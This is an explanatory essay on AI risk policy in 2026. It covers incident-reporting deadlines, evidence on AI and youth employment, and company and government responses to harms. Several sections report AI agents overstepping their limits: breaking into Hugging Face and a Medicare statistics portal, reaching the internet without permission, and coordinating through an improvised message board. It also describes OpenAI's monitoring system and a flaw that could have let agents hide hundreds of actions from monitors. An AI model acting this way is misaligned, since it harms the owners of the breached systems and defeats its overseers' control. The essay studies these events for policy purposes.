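Laws can require companies to report incidents they would rather keep quiet. The table gives the reporting deadlines in California's SB 53, the EU's AI Act and the Act's code of practice.

| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it |
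| SB 53 | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" |
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after learning that the model was involved |
| EU code of practice | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days, counted the same way |
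| EU code of practice | A death | 10 days, counted the same way |
| EU code of practice | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days, counted the same way |

California's SB 53 requires developers to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, according to the law's text as reproduced by Counsel Stack. An analysis for the California Assembly instead describes SB 53 as requiring a report within 15 days "of the incident". The difference matters because a company that takes six months to notice an incident can report it six months after it happened and still comply.

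SB 53 also defines a critical safety incident narrowly, mainly as an event that kills or injures someone or brings about a catastrophe as the law defines it. The definition also covers a model that deceives its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An agent that breaks into a government website and injures nobody may not count. A law that mainly requires reports of disasters will give little early warning of them. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses as well as crashes, because near misses are far more common and often have the same causes.

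The reports are more useful to regulators than to the public. Developers submit them confidentially, according to *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a page from Cal OES, the state's emergency office. Large developers must also send summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026), from the legal research group LawAI, describes these summaries as quarterly. LawAI could identify only two developers publicly known to be covered by the law in January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI counted as large. The emergency office must report on the incidents to the legislature every year from 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. An incident that a company reports a week after the first report is due might not appear until the January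 2028 report.

### Jobs for young workers

In May 2025, Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, according to Marketplace's *The tough job market for new college grads* (2025). He specified which jobs could be lost, what share of them and by when, so people could start checking the prediction.

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), in which three Stanford economists used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Their main sample had 3.5 to 5 million employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do, divided them into five groups, and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

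Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. If employment started at 100 in both, it is now 89 in the exposed occupations and 110 in the others:

89 ÷ 110 = 0.81

Young people's employment in exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment elsewhere. Nearly half of this gap comes from growth elsewhere, so the figure doesn't mean that 19% of their jobs have disappeared.

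Older workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. The gap among young workers came mostly from employers hiring fewer of them, rather than from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary the economists published in August 2026, reports that the gap was 15% in July 2025. If it kept growing by four points every 11 months, it would reach about 36% by May 2030, when Amodei's five years end, which would be a serious loss for young people but still short of half. The economists don't predict whether the gap will grow, stop or reverse.

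They also say they can't yet tell how much of the gap AI caused. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, some of the differences began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the harm in one of those surveys and did not find it. They studied unemployment among American graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, when the latest graduates were looking for work. According to Reporter.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη «σκοτώνει» θέσεις εργασίας για τους αποφοίτους πανεπιστημίων;*, the rate was 7.3%. That was higher than the summer before, but within the range of summer averages since 2022, which TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* gave as 6.3% to 7.8%. Fairlie and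 Wu also found no significant rise compared with older graduates or with young people who had no degree. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added nearly two points to the rate, but this broader rate had not risen significantly either.

These findings are compatible with Stanford's. If a graduate can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a café, employment in an exposed occupation falls but unemployment doesn't rise. The survey is also much smaller than ADP's records, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues say such surveys are too imprecise to track young workers in exposed occupations. Fairlie and Wu's result is good evidence against a sudden collapse in graduate employment, but weaker evidence against a gradual shift of graduates out of the jobs they trained for.

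### Remote work as the other suspect

The strongest rival explanation for the gap is that employers are less willing to hire beginners who work from home, because they are harder to supervise and may learn more slowly without experienced colleagues nearby. Most jobs that people can do from home are office jobs that AI can help with, so researchers who measure only one of these influences can attribute the other's effect to it.

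Suppose there are 100 occupations of equal size. Remote work cuts the hiring of beginners by 10%, and AI has no effect at all.

| | Suited to remote work | Not suited to remote work |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed to AI | 40 occupations, hiring down 10% | 10 occupations, no change |
| Not exposed to AI | 10 occupations, hiring down 10% | 40 occupations, no change |

Hiring falls by an average of 8% across the occupations exposed to AI (40 × 10% ÷ 50) and by 2% across the others. A researcher who ignored remote work would find a gap of six percentage points and might attribute it to AI. She could discover the mistake by comparing occupations within each column, but only because 20 occupations have one feature without the other.

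Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, made this kind of comparison using records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they looked at AI and remote work separately, each seemed to explain a fall of about five percentage points in beginners' share of new hires by 2025 in jobs with high exposure, relative to jobs with low exposure. When they looked at both together, the effect of remote work remained, but that of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

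Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. The Harvard economist David Deming says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that the hiring of beginners began falling about six months before ChatGPT came out. According to the same article, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York analysis found that employers were less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in unemployment. A working paper by the economist Joshua Mask found no consistent negative effects in occupations exposed to AI, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young job seekers* (2026).

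But Brynjolfsson and colleagues also allowed for remote work, and their gap remained. The gap was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they use it to support their own work. Remote work doesn't obviously explain that difference. *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, used government records and found that early-career employment fell by 12% in the most exposed industries and states over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release.

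That paper describes the fall in hiring as immediate, which counts somewhat against AI as the cause. Marketplace, citing Goldman Sachs, reported in mid-2025 that only about 6% of American firms had adopted AI, so few employers can have been replacing beginners with it in early 2023. Employers may have hired less because they expected to use AI later, but remote work is a simpler explanation for a fall that began before or soon after ChatGPT appeared. Remote work explains less well why the gap kept growing until June 2026. Lambert and Schindler, whose data end in 2025, don't rule out strong effects of AI on the labour market. Both causes may have contributed, with AI becoming more important later.

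People had therefore predicted this harm, chosen an indicator and measured a baseline, but they still disagreed about the cause and had only part of a monitoring plan. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* shows the employment figures alongside other indicators, and the economists plan to update them every month, but no government has promised to act if the gap reaches, say, 25%.

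Such a promise would have to specify the measure as well as the number. Earlier versions of the Stanford paper emphasised estimates that adjusted for changes affecting whole firms, and reported declines of 13% and then 16%. The economists now prefer the simpler comparison, partly because it needs fewer modelling choices. They sensibly recalculated the earlier figure so that readers could compare the results on the same basis. A government that had tied a policy to the old measure would have had to either keep a measure the economists no longer preferred or change the rule partway through.

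A subsidy for employers who hire and train beginners could help whether AI or remote work is to blame, so a government can decide now what level of harm would trigger it. The government needs much better evidence of the cause before it restricts AI to protect jobs, because a restriction would help only if AI is to blame. Lambert and Schindler think that better management can solve much of the problem with remote work, whereas AI would call for "more dramatic" remedies.

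### Agents acting without permission

When an AI agent breaks into somebody's computers, the cause is much easier to establish, because the company running the agent can search its own records for the attack. The two best-documented cases of 2026 both involved OpenAI's agents. The table gives the Medicare dates in Australian time.

| Event | Hugging Face | Australia's Medicare statistics portal |
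|---|---|---|
| Agents broke in | 11 to 13 July | 19 June |
| Somebody noticed | Hugging Face, during the attack | OpenAI, by 12 August |
| OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | About 20 July | 10 September |
| The public learned of it | 16 July, and of OpenAI's role on 21 July | 24 September |

With help from a Chinese open-weight model, Hugging Face ended an attack on its systems two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. On 16 July the company announced that the attacker was an autonomous AI agent, but it did not know whose. OpenAI acknowledged its role five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

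OpenAI had the records but didn't at first connect them to the incident at Hugging Face. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel some Hugging Face login credentials that its own investigation had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, and OpenAI realised only then that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

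CyberScoop, a computer security news site, reports that the behaviour behind the attack emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, later reviewed the incident, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) explains that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their review therefore did not cover most of the period in which OpenAI might have noticed the behaviour and stopped it.

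Nobody noticed when one of OpenAI's internal agents broke into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government later released to parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent retrieved both public and non-public files from the portal. OpenAI found the incident in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and had documented it by 12 August.

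OpenAI and Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, then both handled the warning slowly. OpenAI sent it on 10 September to an email address for security tips from the public. Agency staff read the email about 36 hours later, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. They rated the incident "low" in impact, and the prime minister's office didn't hear about it until 19 September.

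Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters in New York that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform his government, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) also quotes him as saying that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage".

The email arrived 83 days after the agent broke in. Albanese's dates, 18 June and 10 September, are 84 days apart because the first is in American time and the second is in Australian time. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident and at least 29 more to tell Services Australia.

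If OpenAI discovered the incident on 12 August, Australia would have heard by 27 August under a 15-day reporting deadline like the one in California's SB 53, only 14 days earlier than it did. SB 53 itself probably did not apply, since nobody was hurt, and a report under it would have gone to an office in California. A duty to search agents' records regularly could have saved more time. If OpenAI had found the incident within two weeks and reported it within another two, the delay would have been at most 28 days.

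OpenAI also decided for itself how quickly to inform the public. On 18 September, an Australian official noted news reports that the company had disclosed six more security incidents overseas. OpenAI said it would publish incidents within six business days if they were "ready for disclosure", which it judges itself, and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. Six business days is shorter than California's 15 days, but 12 business days is slightly longer.

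### What happens during a delay

AI keeps improving while a warning is on its way. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles at a steady rate, then over a delay it grows by:

growth = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

The table assumes a doubling time of four months, roughly the pace that Anthropic reported in June 2026.

| Delay | Example | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 9 days | From the start of the Hugging Face attack until OpenAI traced it | 1.05-fold |
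| 15 days | California's deadline after discovery | 1.09-fold |
| 54 days | From the Medicare breach until OpenAI had documented it | 1.4-fold |
| 83 days | From the Medicare breach until OpenAI's email to the agency | 1.6-fold |
| 6 months | A hypothetical slower warning | 2.8-fold |

If the best agents could complete an eight-hour task when the Medicare breach happened, they could complete a task of nearly 13 hours by the time Services Australia received the email 83 days later, a 1.6-fold increase. The increase would be 1.3-fold with a doubling time of seven months and 1.9-fold with a doubling time of three months.

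The danger may not have grown by the same amount, because an agent that can work for longer isn't automatically more likely to break rules, and OpenAI may have improved its safeguards in the meantime. But officials who learn in September how an agent behaved in June are partly preparing for a model that companies have already replaced.

Delay also makes the count of incidents too low. Suppose AI agents cause two break-ins a month and each takes 83 days to discover. At any moment, victims are unaware of about five recent break-ins (2 a month × 2.7 months). If the number of break-ins is doubling every four months, a regulator who counts the discovered ones sees only about 62% of the current rate (1 ÷ 1.6).

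The regulator might try to make up for late reports by acting at a lower count, but a count low enough to catch a rise in time would also be reached constantly in ordinary months. In the school example, attacks averaged 20 a month and the officials wanted to act at 30. If the attacks start doubling every four months, they reach 30 a month after about 71 days. Officials who hear of each attack 83 days late would still see the old average of 20 at that point. When their figures reached 30, the true number would be about 48. The only real solution is to get the information sooner.

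### How good the predictions have been

Earlier information is more useful if people know what to look for, so it matters how well they predict AI's progress and its effects. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. "Superforecasters", people with outstanding records of predicting events, gave it 2.3%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. One such surprise is only weak evidence of poor forecasting, since events with an 8.6% chance do sometimes happen. But the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) says recent test results suggest that the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

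Some forecasts will take decades to check. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute reports on a survey about when AI will be better than a leading professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. If this happens before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Past forecasts underestimated progress on tests, which is a reason to prepare for an earlier date. But doing well on tests is easier than doing every part of a job, so this doesn't show that the new forecasts are wrong.

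Predictions about jobs, by contrast, have tended to overestimate the harm. Fairlie and Wu quote Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, who worried that 2026's graduates might face their highest unemployment rate in years, but their own figures for the summer were within the usual range. They also report that Sam Altman had expected AI to displace more workers by now than it has. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect fast technical progress to have slow effects on employment, because companies take years to reorganise their work around a new technology. An AI agent can break into a website without any such reorganisation, so slow effects on jobs are little reason to expect other harms to arrive slowly.

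A correct prediction may also be too general to help anyone catch the harm. People had warned for years that AI systems might do things their users had not permitted. OpenAI knew of that danger but still took weeks to find the Medicare breach, because nobody had predicted that an agent working on a question about medical spending would break into a statistics portal. To catch the breach in time, OpenAI needed to check its agents' activity on every task for unauthorised access.

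People can't choose an indicator for a harm they haven't imagined. A government that monitored only predicted dangers would have watched for AI manipulation of elections and missed the problems with AI companions.

Good records help people find harms they didn't predict, because they can search the records again when they learn of a new kind of harm. OpenAI could find the Medicare breach in August only because it had kept records of what its agents did in June. Hospitals and schools could record when AI played a part in a patient's or a pupil's problems, without deciding in advance which problems to expect. Keeping such records reduces privacy, particularly when they include people's conversations with a model, and somebody has to search them. People also need a simple way to report harms that fit no existing category. Services Australia's public inbox provided one, but staff checked it only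 once a day.

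## Whether small harms come first and society can recover from them

The argument for going ahead and dealing with harms as they appear also depends on the early harms being small and repairable, and on people learning from them how to prevent larger ones. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan rely on computer security's long record of such harms.

### Worms and bug-finding tools

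A worm is a program that copies itself between computers over a network without anyone opening a file. Worms did billions of dollars of damage. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that attackers had a huge advantage for a while, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and that government action might have reduced the harm. But society beat worms without restricting access to computers or the internet. Software companies got better at issuing patches to fix flaws, built safer browsers and operating systems, tested programs automatically, and paid "bug bounties" to people who reported flaws.

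Patching works well against worms because protecting most computers also protects the rest. Suppose each infected computer reaches two others before its owner cleans it. If nobody has the patch, infections double each round. If 60% of computers have it, each infected computer infects only 0.8 others on average (2 × 0.4), and the worm dies out. Other people's patches don't protect a hospital from a criminal who has targeted it, because he can attack it directly.

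Kapoor and Narayanan's other example is software that finds flaws in other software. A fuzzer feeds a program many odd inputs and records which ones make it crash. A symbolic execution engine works out which inputs would send a program down each of its possible paths. These tools have been "superhuman" at finding flaws for years, and anyone can download them for free. They still became mainly defensive, because defenders could use them too, had deeper access to the systems they were testing, and paid for much of the work.

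The history of fuzzers is good evidence that a powerful tool for finding flaws doesn't automatically favour attackers. But a fuzzer usually only finds a crash, and a skilled person then has to work out how to turn it into an attack. The shortage of people who can do this has protected everyone else. Astra found new flaws and turned them into working attacks, so that history is a less reliable guide to what happens next.

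Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, lists other precedents. Locks and lockpicks, and viruses and antivirus software, competed until they reached a new balance, without catastrophe. He doubts that AI must follow the same pattern, because AI may soon help to build better AI, whereas cars could not improve themselves. He also mentions the early "safety chaos" of meatpacking and coal mining, which regulators eventually ended. Mining killed a great many people before then, so harms that are normal for a new technology can still be large.

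### How long defenders have

A company can give defenders a head start by restricting a new model while they use it to find and fix flaws. The head start ends when criminals can download an equally capable open-weight model. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute put two leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind on hacking tasks.

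Whether that is long enough depends on the slowest organisations. The table follows one software flaw at a large bank and another at a small hospital. All the delays are hypothetical.

| Step | Large bank | Small hospital |
|---|---|---|
| The software supplier gets access to the restricted model | 0 days | 60 days |
| The supplier finds the flaw and releases a patch | 30 days | 30 days |
| The organisation installs the patch | 7 days | 90 days |
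| Total | 37 days | 180 days |
| Time exposed if an open-weight model catches up in four months | None | About 60 days |
| Time exposed if it takes seven months | None | None |

Organisations can be slow to fix a known weakness. Microsoft released a patch for the flaw behind the WannaCry attack on 14 March 2017, but many British hospitals still hadn't installed it when the attack began 59 days later. The attack disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England, and hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments. The hospitals recovered, which supports the view that society can survive a large computer attack, but two months' notice was not enough to prevent the disruption.

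A patch can also take a long time to reach users. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that popular web software uses. Brotli's developers removed the cause from the source code in February 2026, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but didn't release a new version. OpenAI's agents discovered the danger months later, while testing the company's defences, and updated versions followed. Until then, an attacker could have run their own code on affected systems. The fix had existed for about seven months, longer than some estimates of the whole head start. However, AI found the flaw while working for a defender, as Kapoor and Narayanan would hope.

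Restricting a model can also slow defenders down. OpenAI's early limits on Astra's security work kept out most defenders, though it planned to let them in later. A hospital doesn't need access itself if its software suppliers have it, but early access for other defenders does little for a hospital whose supplier is still waiting.

Kapoor and Narayanan prefer building defences to restricting models partly because restrictions could fail suddenly, for example if a single discovery made models much cheaper to train. An unprepared society would then suffer more. Someone who wants to slow AI down could reply that the hospital in the table needs only two more months. A delay would help the hospital as long as it also held back the open-weight model by two months.

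### Harms that nobody can patch

A software company can send a patch to a million computers overnight, and a hospital can restore its files from a backup. A pandemic is much harder to repair, because vaccines take time to develop and can't bring back people who have already died. Regulators first authorised a fully tested COVID-19 vaccine in December 2020, nearly 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, which was exceptionally fast. If infections double every week unchecked, one case becomes about 130,000 (2¹⁷) in 17 weeks, or about four months.

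Kapoor and Narayanan therefore want to stop a biological attack after the attacker has learned what to do but still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. They suggest screening DNA orders, tracking dangerous supplies and using AI to assess the risk of new compounds. They would also ask trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find gaps in the defences.

All these measures work before anyone is harmed, so Wildavsky would have called most of them anticipation rather than resilience. The first successful attack with a contagious virus may already be a disaster.

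DNA screening also needs far more complete adoption than patching does. A company that makes DNA to order screens each request by comparing the sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. If 95% of companies do this, a terrorist can still look for one that doesn't, whereas in the worm example, patching 60% of computers was enough to protect the others. Adoption has also been slow. The US government first issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010, and Kapoor and Narayanan were still asking for better screening 16 years later. At that speed, a few months of warning about a model that can help with biological weapons would make little difference unless most of the screening was already in place.

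### Whether safety measures only postpone a failure

If small harms teach people how to avoid large ones, preventing the small ones might be a mistake. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) develop an extreme version of this worry in *AI safety*. They argue that if AI is certain to fail, safety measures may just postpone the failure until AI is more powerful. They present this as a puzzle because the reasoning seems sound but the conclusion is hard to believe.

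Their example is a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall. It is better to refuse, because a fall from four feet will break a few bones and a fall from much higher will kill her. Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. AI will certainly fail. The authors suggest counting as a failure any event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
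2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that AI is expected to have when it first fails.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things go worse.

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 gives the third premise some support. The company released Astra, the most capable model it had ever deployed widely, because it considered the safeguards good enough. The safeguards allowed it to release a more capable model, as chalk allows a climber to go higher. Cappelen and colleagues also argue that AI that seems safe attracts more investment, which speeds up progress towards dangerous AI.

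The first premise is much more doubtful, although the argument can survive without complete certainty. Suppose that, without safety measures, AI is sure to fail early and kill 20,000 people. With them, it may never fail, but a failure would kill 500,000. The measures reduce the expected number of deaths only if:

chance of failure with safety measures < 20,000 ÷ 500,000 = 4%

If the later failure would kill 40,000 instead, the measures only have to bring the chance below 50%. So a person who expects the damage to grow very fast can accept the conclusion while thinking failure is fairly unlikely.

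Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to expect safeguards to fail eventually. The first, which they call bottlenecking, is that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, such as programmers, regulators and off switches, which limits how reliable it can become. The second, a "perfection barrier", is that preventing every disaster requires precision that causing damage does not. The third is that even if AI strengthens protection as fast as it increases danger, the balance between them will fluctuate. Danger needs to get ahead only once, and the later it does, the more damage it can do.

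These are reasons to expect trouble, but they don't make it certain. If the chance of failure stays at 5% a year, there is a 79% chance of at least one failure within 30 years (1 − 0.95³⁰), and over a long enough period failure is almost certain. If the chance starts at 5% and halves every year, the total chance over all future years is only about 10%. Cappelen and colleagues' argument therefore depends on the yearly risk ceasing to fall at some point, and human error is a plausible reason it would. But if the risk stopped falling at one in 10,000 a year, people could expect thousands of years of benefits before a failure, and the certainty of eventual failure would be a poor reason to refuse safety measures now.

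Another objection is that the first failure may not be the one that matters most. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. They agree that a person who can save only the village should save it, even though the first successful attack will then be much bigger. But they add that losing the village might lead the town to protect itself. If we count only deaths, losing the village saves lives overall when it raises the town's chance of survival by more than 6.7 percentage points (2,000 ÷ 30,000). The villagers could fairly object to being used as a warning, but what people learn from an early harm still has to be weighed against the harm itself.

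Cappelen and colleagues argue less convincingly against people who hope to learn from failure. They reply that if giving the climber chalk is a mistake on one climb, it is a mistake on every climb. This assumes that she is as likely to fall on the second climb as on the first, but she may have learned something from the first. Their better reply is that people and organisations may apply the lessons more slowly than AI improves.

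The argument also applies to some safety measures much more than to others. As one reader of Cappelen and colleagues pointed out on the forum LessWrong, many safety advocates mainly want a halt. A halt keeps the climber where she is, and the authors say their argument might support banning some AI research. The argument also doesn't count against a mat under the climber, such as a hospital's ability to work without computers. The authors warn that measures to limit damage could make the time of failure less predictable, which is worse on average if the damage grows quickly. For example, if the damage is the square of the year in which AI fails, failure in year 5 does 25 units of damage, but an even chance of failure in year 1 or year 9 does 41 on average. It is hard to see why a hospital's paper records would make the time of failure less predictable.

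The argument is strongest against filters and monitors that let a company build or release something more dangerous than it otherwise would. To justify relying on them, the company has to show that they reduce the chance of failure by more than they increase the damage a failure would cause.

### What people corrected in 2026

The break-ins by OpenAI's agents were fairly small harms. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the models in the July attack hacked Hugging Face and four other services. No one died, and the victims could repair their systems, so the incidents are a reasonable test of whether small harms lead to correction.

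People often recognise a small harm as a warning only after a larger one has happened, as with the attack on Hugging Face. On 12 May, an agent in training left a note asking other agents for a missing file, according to OpenAI's account of the incident. Later that month, one of the company's teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled an incident on 5 July did not know about the message board. The attack began six days later. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

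OpenAI reacted much more strongly to the attack itself. It immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever scores well. This pause covered its latest models intended for release and lasted two weeks, and other pauses followed.

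| What the company held back | Until when | What it did in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks, by mid-August | Isolated its research systems and extended its monitoring |
| OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | 28 August | Introduced stricter requirements for security and evidence of good behaviour |
| Some of Anthropic's training | Several weeks in the summer | Reviewed its security |
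| OpenAI's training of its most capable models, after another incident in September | 1 October | Barred internet access and had agents attack its defences |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled | Developed GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released on 17 November |

The August changes addressed the cause of the problem. OpenAI had previously monitored only some of the research runs in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text and pass suspicious cases to automated systems that investigate them more thoroughly. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within another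 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If this works as planned, staff could stop an attack like the one on Hugging Face in about an hour instead of days. The monitoring takes substantial computing power, equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run.

Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards it already used for released products would have prevented the attack. It had not applied them to the research systems where the attack began.

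The correction was also incomplete. In September, within weeks of the August restart, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained the incident and paused again. It then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before it resumed training. The September incident was smaller than the July one, which is encouraging, but two incidents are too few to show a trend.

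On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses from an earlier review of OpenAI's systems. One could have allowed agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood had not verified the patches. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Many of those incidents may have been trivial, but early harms this common can't be treated as rare warnings.

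The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that companies can learn. OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at staying within its permitted scope or at telling users what it had done. Cancelling it hurt OpenAI commercially at a bad time, since Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. But the next version followed less than two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Anthropic's pause was similarly limited. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, described it as temporary and covering only some training. Both companies decided for themselves when they had done enough.

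### The White House accord

The American government's main response was also voluntary. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. It has four layers:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that staff fix any problems.
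3. An outside auditor checks the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the company's board reviews the auditors' reports and makes sure that somebody acts on them.

This would address some of what went wrong at OpenAI. An internal team with the right job might have passed on the warning signs from May, and an outside auditor could check whether patches work. But according to Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord*, the accord has no penalties or supervising agency and does not specify what an auditor must test. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this kind of gap a loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells AI assessments, so she would profit from stricter rules, but the question is fair because a company that may choose both its auditor and the tests can pass an audit without being safe.

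The signatories did not set dates until 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to hold the first board reviews by 31 January, 202 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it would roughly triple in that time.

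The government may still take stronger action than the accord. A federal task force that Trump announced on 4 October is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The task force is also considering how existing liability law could apply to AI companies. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) explains that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, is investigating several AI companies and is expected to demand documents and testimony from executives. Unlike the accord, an investigation can produce evidence that a company would rather not share.

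All of these corrections deal with AI companies' own conduct. If a criminal uses an open-weight model to attack a hospital, no AI company can pause the model, and the hospital has to rely on its own patches and backups.

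## What waiting costs, and whether rivals make it pointless

The AI companies' pauses in 2026 lasted weeks. People who oppose longer ones give three reasons, often without distinguishing them: patients would die waiting for better medicine, a rival country would take the lead, and one company's restraint would achieve nothing if others carried on. Which reasons apply depends on who pauses. A worldwide pause would still make patients wait, but no country would take the lead. Patients would lose little if only one company paused, because its rivals would go on developing the medicine.

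### Lives lost during a delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom puts the number of deaths worldwide at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. If a more capable AI led to treatments that prevented 1% of them, each year of delay would mean about 620,000 more deaths. This version of the argument doesn't require superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

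Pausing AI development for a year may delay medical progress by less than a year. Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours argues that people are far from making full use of existing models, which could still transform medicine. Bostrom himself doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then have to reach patients. A government that slowed AI could recover some of the lost time by paying for faster trials. But if only the next generation of models can find a particular cure, the patients who need it will wait the full extra year.

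Bostrom's argument concerns a much larger benefit. He first compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Without it, he assumes, people alive today have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If building it would immediately kill everyone with probability x, it still raises life expectancy when:

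(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

The condition holds for any x below about 97%. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. The patient may do better to wait if surgeons are improving, but he could die in the meantime. In the simplest version of the model, people should wait until the risk of disaster has fallen to:

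acceptable risk = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly risk of death without superintelligence (1 ÷ 40, or 2.5%), m₁ is the risk with it (1 ÷ 1,400, or 0.07%), and r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk of disaster. The table applies his formula to four rates of progress.

| Yearly fall in the risk of disaster | Go ahead once the risk is down to | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
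|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
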